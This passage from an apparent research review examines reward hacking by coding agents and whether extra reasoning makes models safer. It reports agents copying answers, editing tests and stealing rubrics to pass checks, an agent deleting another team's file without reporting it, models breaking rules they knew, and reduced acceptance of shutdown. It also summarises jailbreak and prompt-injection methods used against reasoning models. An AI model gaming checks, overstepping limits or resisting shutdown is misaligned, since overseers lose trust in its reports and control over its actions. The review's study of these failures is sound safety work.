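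An earlier study by the same team, in the paper's appendix, followed agents for 100 steps as they tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents could measure the speed of the kernel on its own, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. At step 10, the share of tasks with a faster kernel was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training. By step 100, the gap had grown to 57.8 points. Some of this gap may come from genuine speedups that had little effect on training. If a kernel takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide.

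The researchers also had the models check their own work for reward hacking after each improvement. This lowered the hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1% but raised it on a set of algorithm design problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Gaming the tests or falling short

The lookup table was plainly an attempt to game the tests, but Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that such exploits were rare. The most common failure was what they call feature isolation, where each feature works alone but the parts don't share the information they need. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. The researchers say this was not deliberate, but it counts as reward hacking under their measure.

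An honest programmer of limited ability could also produce a large gap. Suppose every feature works alone and any two features work together 90% of the time. A query that uses four features depends on six pairs, so it works 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and the gap is 47 points. For a better programmer, whose pairs work 98% of the time, the gap is 11 points. Larger programs have more features to combine and weaker models make more mistakes, so both main trends in SpecBench could arise without any gaming.

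Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could connect the features when the tests rewarded doing so. The gap grew by 25 points in the compiler task and barely changed in several others. When an agent still fails with tests that reward the right behaviour, lack of ability is the more likely explanation. The database result is harder to interpret, because a failing test both gives the agent a reason to fix a fault and helps it find the fault.

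The researchers also examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed the entire suite of more than 900 C programs that its developers had relied on. On SpecBench it had a gap of 14.5 points, against a median of 55 for agents working alone with tree search. Nearly all of its failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The original suite contained only valid programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but it looks more like an oversight shared by the model and its supervisors.

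One way to distinguish these cases is to ask whether the code would be useful without the tests. The database program would still answer simple queries, and the supervised compiler would still compile most valid programs. The lookup table would be useless for any program not already in it.

### Cheating when an honest solution can't pass

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) looked for cheating in the agents' code and actions instead of inferring it from a gap. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained the tests, so an agent could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. Automated checks and language-model judges flagged suspicious solutions for a person to review. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

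| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied answers or altered tests, 145 ordinary problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a heuristic solution, 145 ordinary problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Copied answers or altered tests, 9 ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |

A heuristic solution is a partial method, such as solving small cases properly and always answering zero for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count this as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, because it may be the agent's best effort.

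Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three cheated far more often when an honest solution might not pass. In a similar experiment in *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, agents often hacked the tests when a sorting task was impossible, even if the prompt prohibited it, and many acknowledged that they were being dishonest. Agents cheat in these cases partly because an honest solution may not pass and partly because they care more about passing than about following the rules. An agent with the opposite priority would report that it had failed.

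Gabor and colleagues also compared ten models in the same set-up. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less on both ordinary and ambiguous problems. This did not hold across developers. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 and o4-mini cheated more than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which stood out for cheating on the ordinary ones. Cheating showed no significant overall trend over time. They caution that a fixed set of problems becomes easier as models improve, so cheating may have moved to harder tasks that the benchmark doesn't include.

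Their review also shows that a gap can be an unreliable measure of cheating. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the held-out tests, while some honest solutions failed one because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. In other attempts, Claude copied in the answers to only a few tests and still failed some of the visible ones.

### What higher effort changes

More effort can change which solutions an agent attempts. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten machine-learning research projects and four hours to improve the training algorithm in each. The researchers then ran the submitted code from scratch and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agents could not access. A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm and 1.0 is the best possible result.

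At the lowest effort setting, 8% of submissions changed how the model learned, for example by giving it a different objective. The rest changed only things like the length of training. At the highest setting, 64% changed how the model learned, and the average score was 0.196, up from 0.094. With OpenAI's models, the median agent also ran 16 trial evaluations, up from 4, and edited 246 lines, up from 18.

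Chi and colleagues conclude that more effort makes agents more willing to attempt the changes that pay off but doesn't improve the attempts. Their figures support this only in part. Submissions that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226, and the others averaged 0.126. At those averages, increasing the share of such submissions from 8% to 64% would raise the overall score from 0.134 to 0.190, a little over half of the actual increase. Some of the rest probably came from agents completing more of their work, since 12 of the 19 attempts that scored zero were at the two lowest effort settings.

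No model's scores rose steadily with effort. Claude Opus 5's average fell from 0.278 at high effort to 0.190 at extra-high. But it attempted each task only once per setting, and a drop from 1.0 to 0.144 on one task lowered the average by 0.086, nearly all of the decline.

On that task, the original code used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve puzzles. The submissions with perfect scores generated many puzzles, worked out the best moves and trained the model to copy those moves. This was legitimate because the rules allowed agents to change anything except the evaluation, but someone who wanted a better reinforcement learning method might see it as a way around the task. An agent that makes bolder changes at high effort could also be more likely to find an exploit. AI4AI-Bench can't show whether this happens, because agents had no access to the evaluator. Its results show that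 the effort setting can change an agent's strategy, so an agent that behaves differently at higher effort may be following a different plan rather than carrying out the same plan more competently.

### Detecting a hack by how early it pays off

A reasoning trace can conceal a cheat. If the prompt accidentally contains the answer, a model may write a plausible derivation that happens to end there. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, proposed a way to detect such cases without judging whether the reasoning looks honest:

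1. Cut the trace off at several points.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately and record the average proxy reward.
3. Plot this reward against the share of the trace that the model had written, and calculate the area under the curve.
4. Flag the answer as a hack if the area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

These invented figures show the difference between an honest answer and a hack:

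| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the model works out the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Reward if the model uses a leaked answer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 |

Wang and colleagues tested the method on small models they had trained on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics version, the problem's ID number was the correct answer. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. They identified the real hacks by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one or by grading the response with a sound checker.

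They measured detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. In one mathematics experiment, their method scored nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the traces. In the corresponding programming experiment, the scores were 0.6 and under 0.1.

The method assumes that a hack takes less reasoning than a real solution and therefore earns its reward earlier. The lookup table only partly fits this assumption. It was much shorter than the genuine compiler but appeared later in the search, so a hack that is easy to carry out may still take a lot of computation to find. Other hacks are complicated to carry out. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks,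 using various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric.

The method could also wrongly flag an honest model that has learned to find the answer immediately, although the honest models in Wang and colleagues' experiments kept low scores throughout training. It needs a reasoning trace to truncate. When a faulty checker accepted any program containing the word "else", the smallest model learned to exploit it without writing any reasoning.

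*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes whose use a program can detect, so it does not have to infer cheating from effort. Detection is reliable for the planted loopholes, but not for others that an agent might find.

### Cheating rates in current models

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table takes the rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, and the other rates from the tracker's page.

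| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An average cheating rate can hide different patterns. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and it might have misunderstood that one situation. A model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario has the same rate but would be a risk everywhere. A low rate could also mean either that a model avoids cheating on principle or that it can finish the tasks honestly. Testing each model at several effort settings, and on tasks it can't complete, would help separate these explanations.

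*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, as well as fooling a test. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. The agent might have known that the file was in use and deleted it anyway, or it might not have checked. More reasoning could prevent a failure to check, but not necessarily a knowing deletion.

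Some models cheat even when they know the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated in a set of cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

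Clear instructions can still reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict warnings reduced cheating from about a third of attempts to under a tenth. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test system.

Thaman (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited shortcuts from 0.6% to 13.9%, according to Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues. We would expect an increase if training sometimes rewards shortcuts, but the result doesn't show whether a model learns to value high scores or only learns particular tricks.

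Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied what about 20,000 agents, running on six models, saw before they started work. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The example might have taught agents how to cheat or suggested that cheating was allowed, so Vaid also ran a test that changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected, so seeing how to cheat was enough for most agents.

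## Extra computation as a safety measure

A developer can make a deployed model reason for longer by changing one setting, without retraining it or knowing in advance what might go wrong. If a model often behaves unsafely because it answers before noticing a danger, longer reasoning should make it safer. The developer can reserve the highest setting for the highest-stakes decisions. The case for this measure is strongest when a model knows a clear rule and needs time to apply it.

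### Reasoning about written rules

Earlier safety training taught rules mostly by example. People or other models judged responses, and the model in training had to infer the rules from those judgments. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how Melody Guan and colleagues taught the company's o-series reasoning models the text of the rules instead:

1. They trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
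2. They put the relevant safety rules in its prompt, collected its traces and answers, and kept those that a reward model with access to the rules scored well.
3. They removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so that it learned to recall the rules in its trace.
4. They used reinforcement learning with the same reward model to improve how it reasoned about the rules.

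In one example, a user sent a coded message asking how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police finding out. The model o1 decoded the message, recalled that its policy rules out help with breaking the law, and refused. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training, better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from extra computation, because o1 had also learned the rules differently.

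### Attacks on models that reason for longer

A month later, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied only the amount of reasoning. It tested attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at several effort levels, with no extra training against the attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker used this space to try to make the model give a wrong answer. Some attacks filled it with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second model revised the attack after each failure. In most of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

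Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing its effort level. They continued until they had found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Effort level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

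If each attempt at a level has the same chance of success, the averages have standard errors of about 2.5 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. The lowest level is probably easier to attack than the highest, but the order of the middle three may be due to chance. Extra reasoning slowed attackers but did not stop them, since they found all 20 prompts at every level.

More reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. When asked how people had got away with plagiarism in the past, a model gave general information. The automatic grader counted this as a violation, though a person might disagree. An attacking model could also rewrite a harmful request to hide its purpose, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy.

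Attackers can also target the reasoning. One prompt got o1-mini to reason less, which made other attacks more effective. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than in typical ones. In some of these responses, the reasoning was stuck in unproductive loops. As with other comparisons of natural trace lengths, the attack may have caused the long trace.

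Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack: it can tell instructions from data, adequate rules exist, the model knows those rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments showed that extra computation helps with the last requirement. They compare the model to a judge, who applies a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix a bad law.

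Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar results in 12 open-weight models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the budget grew, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success rate at not revealing a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for openly harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at about 70%.

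When Wu and colleagues examined the traces instead of the answers, longer reasoning looked worse. The share of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces free of the injected content fell from about 90% to under 20%. If each token has a small chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A trace may mention an injected instruction only to reject it, so not all of these cases are dangerous. But a secret in a visible trace has already leaked, and a model that uses tools while it reasons can do harm before it reaches an answer.

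Reasoning also helps little if the model misperceives its input. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that maximum reasoning lowered the success rate of one set of altered images against an o1 model only from 46% to 39%. They propose that extra computation protects a model more if its training included material similar to the attack. They tested this on image-reading models by adding an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. The model with the most training against attacks became much harder to fool, while the model with no such training became slightly easier to fool.

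A newer reasoning model gained little from longer traces until the part that processes images was retrained. Shown an altered photograph of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in a 2,048-token trace. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that the snout was absent, and answered incorrectly.

### Effort levels in 2026

Newer results are mixed. VentureBeat summarises browser tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the testing report published with the model in May 2026. With reasoning on and no safeguards, 31.5% of prompt injections succeeded, down from 50.7% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5% with reasoning on, and to zero across 129 test environments with reasoning off. The difference between reasoning on and off is tiny, but it runs against the 2025 finding. The safeguards had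 a much larger effect than reasoning did.

Attackers still benefit from trying repeatedly. VentureBeat also reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, with reasoning on and no safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, more than 98% would have succeeded by the 20th, so some attacks must be much easier to resist than others. An attacker who keeps trying until something works is in effect running best-of-N sampling with a perfect checker.

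Higher effort may slightly worsen misbehaviour that no attacker causes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models satisfied the wording of a task in ways its designers did not intend. Every model did this more often at high effort than at low, although the effect was weak and varied between test environments. Reinforcement learning for reasoning had a clearer effect, raising the rate by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open-weight models. Common countermeasures applied at answer time did not eliminate the behaviour.

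OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk scenarios, with fewer unnecessary refusals. The two models also differ in their training, so this comparison can't show how much reasoning effort contributes.

### Shorter traces and less precise weights

Shortening a model's reasoning to save computation could make it less safe. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models that had learned to reason for a requested number of tokens. After safety training, both answered 60 jailbreak prompts safely more often as the reasoning length rose from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

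Balaji and colleagues also tried quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. At 512 tokens, going from 16 bits to 4 cut the share of safe answers from 40% to 10% (from 24 of 60 prompts to 6). Going to 8 bits lowered the share of safe answers by 3 to 7 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 60 prompts. The 8-bit model with 2,048 tokens was nearly as safe as the 16-bit model with 1,024, and took about 19 seconds instead of 15. Extra reasoning can therefore make up for slightly less precise weights. But the 4-bit model was much less safe than the 16-bit model with the same number of tokens, so token count is a poor measure of useful computation.

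### What reasoning training can undo

Training a model to reason can weaken the safety training it already had, and restoring safety can make it reason worse, a trade-off that some researchers call the safety tax. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, tried to avoid this tax by having a model write its own safety lessons. They told it that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, collected its traces and answers, and discarded any that a separate safety model judged unsafe. They then trained the model on the rest, along with its ordinary answers to harmless prompts. The table compares this with other methods for Qwen3-1.7B:

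| Training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.7% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Refusing without reasoning | 38.5% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| Traces from a larger model (STAR-1) | 37.4% | 10.8% | 65.0% |
| The model's own traces (ThinkSafe) | 28.7% | 2.0% | 64.4% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise harm but tended to comply anyway. Its refusals when given the instruction are weak evidence for this, because the instruction indicated the right answer. Stronger evidence is that the trained model refused more harmful requests without the instruction while still accepting nearly all harmless ones. If this interpretation is right, the original failures came from what training had rewarded, and a longer reasoning trace would not reliably have fixed them.

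In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the point in a reasoning trace where safety fails. They gave 19 reasoning models 1,128 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to divide the traces into short steps with labels such as "inferring the user's intent" and "directly harmful content". In a typical safe trace, the model identifies the intent, notes the problem and turns to a safe alternative. In an unsafe trace, the model may also identify the intent but help anyway. Gao and colleagues report that reasoning made mid-sized models safer but led larger ones to give more usable harmful advice, which they attribute to a tendency to always try to help. For instance, Qwen3-30B-A3B had an overall safety score of 76.4, while the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 54.0.

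Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that deliberative alignment leaves some of a model's earlier behaviour in place. They trained small student models on safety reasoning from stronger teacher models. Against an attacker that revised its prompts, the training cut the attacker's success rate from 68% to 18% for one student and from 88% to 68% for another. The remaining failures were partly random, since for many of the prompts that drew an unsafe answer in one attempt, more than half of eight attempts were safe.

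The unsafe answers also left a trace inside the model. While processing them, the student's internal state was closer to that of the base model, the same student before the safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose the best of eight answers, with these average effects on three sets of attacks:

| How the answer was chosen | Change in the attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | Between −0.3% and +2.6% |
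| Highest confidence of the model in its own answer | +46% to +87% |
| Least similarity to the base model | −28% to −35% |

Choosing answers by confidence made them much less safe, even though the method has worked for mathematics. Choosing by similarity improved safety but lowered scores on ordinary tests by 8% to 11%, and it made almost no difference against the attacker that revised its prompts. By the similarity measure, unsafe answers resemble the base model's behaviour. This is consistent with the idea that they are left over from the base model, but does not prove it.

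### When more computation should help

Extra computation can remove an error only if the error is random or comes from stopping early. Suppose a false belief or a wrong goal makes a model act unsafely every time in 1% of situations, and in the other 99% each attempt has a 9% chance of being unsafe because of a random slip. A single attempt is then unsafe 9.9% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts 3.3%, and one over 25 about 1%. More votes can't lower the rate below 1%, and neither can a longer reasoning trace unless it changes the belief or the goal.

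The errors must also be independent enough to cancel. Attempts by the same model share its training, the prompt and any text that an attacker has added. Draws on one fixed situation may be independent, but across situations the attempts tend to fail together. If the errors of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, and each has variance σ², the average of N attempts has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

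If the correlation ρ between attempts is 0.3, ten attempts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and drawing more samples can't raise that number above 3.3 because it doesn't lower ρ. Using a different model or different information can lower ρ.

A check has to be better than the proposals it judges. Suppose that a proposal is right with probability p, and that the check leaves a right proposal alone with probability k and corrects a wrong one with probability r. The result is right with probability

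p × k + (1 − p) × r

which is an improvement only if (1 − p) × r is greater than p × (1 − k). If proposals are right 90% of the time and the check corrects half of the wrong ones, it must spoil fewer than one right proposal in 18. If they are right 99% of the time, the limit is about one in 200. The checker need not be a more capable model if checking is easier than proposing. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes many divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

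Finally, someone must be able to undo the remaining mistakes. Willison (2026) discusses an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it misbehave, but still advises against using such systems where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Even if those attempts had been a random sample of future attacks, the true success rate could be as high as one in 2,000. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to read. If extra reasoning halves the risk of each irreversible action and the owner responds by allowing twice as many, the expected damage stays the same.

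### Four ways to spend 18,000 tokens

Suppose an AI office assistant receives an invoice for $40,000 from a regular supplier, with new bank details. The invoice is fraudulent. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the assistant notices the fraud 70% of the time and otherwise pays. Its owner is willing to let it use 18,000 tokens on the decision.

One trace of 18,000 tokens lets the assistant compare the invoice with years of earlier ones. This is the best choice if the evidence is in the files but takes more than 2,000 tokens to find. It won't help if the files contain no evidence. If training has rewarded the assistant for completing payments, it may use the extra tokens to explain the discrepancy away.

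If a 2,000-token trace has a 70% chance of noticing this particular fraud, a majority vote of nine such traces would stop the payment 90% of the time. The owner could instead require all nine to approve, which would almost never let the fraud through. But if each trace wrongly objects to 5% of genuine invoices, requiring all nine to approve would also hold up 37% of genuine invoices. Neither rule helps if every trace ends before reaching the evidence.

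Selecting one of the nine traces by a score can do better or far worse than voting, depending on what the score rewards. If it rewards careful work, the selected trace will almost certainly be one that identifies the fraud. If it favours completed tasks, the selected trace will be one that pays whenever the nine include one, which happens 96% of the time. Pessimistic selection would limit this damage only if traces that pay were rare, and here they make up 30% of the attempts.

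The owner could also use 2,000 tokens for a proposal and 16,000 for an independent check by another model, which sees the supplier's registered bank details but not the first model's reasoning. If each model misses 30% of frauds, 9% get through when their misses are unrelated and 30% when they miss the same ones. Much of the benefit comes from the registered bank details rather than the extra computation.

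| Use of the tokens | Too little computation | Missing or false knowledge | Wrong objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One longer trace | Reduces it, even when the work needs many steps | Little effect without new information | No reliable effect, and may make it worse |
| A vote | Reduces random slips, but not a search that always stops too early | Can cancel scattered guesses, but reinforces a shared false belief | Reinforces the usual behaviour |
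| Selection by a score | Reduces it if some attempt succeeds and the score recognises it | Helps only if the scorer knows something the model doesn't | Helps only if the score reflects the intended objective |
| An independent check | Catches slips that the checker doesn't share | Reduces it if the checker has other information | Can block the action if the checker has a different objective |

### Whether to rely on it

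Supporters can point out that most defences require someone to anticipate the attack. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist known attacks, but often makes it perform somewhat worse on ordinary tasks. In Zaremba and colleagues' experiments, extra inference-time computation improved the models' general reasoning and also protected them from attacks that nobody had trained them against. Developers can increase computation for high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers, and reduce it for low-risk ones, such as finding a recipe. They can also monitor how much a model reasons, since an unusually short trace may be a sign that an attacker has caused the model to reason less.

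Extra computation is not always cheap, as Sun and colleagues' comparison of effort settings showed. Higher effort also makes a model more capable. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that the Claude Fable 5 family's score on a hard coding benchmark rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort. A malicious user can get the same improvement, and the automated attacker in OpenAI's study was a reasoning model.

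Critics call it "safetywashing" to present gains in capability as gains in safety. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that their work could face this charge. They reply that models made more capable by a larger initial training run had done worse on similar safety tests. This is a fair answer for resistance to attacks, but it doesn't apply to specification gaming or to results such as Claude Sonnet 4 accepting shutdown less often when it reasons longer.

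Readers may also trust long reasoning more than they should. Pathmanathan and Huang found that unsafe answers still tended to follow reasoning that looked competent, so such reasoning doesn't prove that the model took care. The same misplaced trust is built into a safety benchmark, *SafeRBench*, where one twelfth of the overall score rewards longer responses and longer sentences, whatever they contain.

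Safety results at one compute setting may not hold at another. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 that uses parallel computation, it treated the ordinary version's safety results as strong proxies and did not rerun the tests. That is reasonable if the extra attempts mostly remove random slips, but choosing among them by vote or score can also make a model's most common mistake more frequent. The system card for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with reasoning effort. Developers could likewise report safety results for every effort level they sell.
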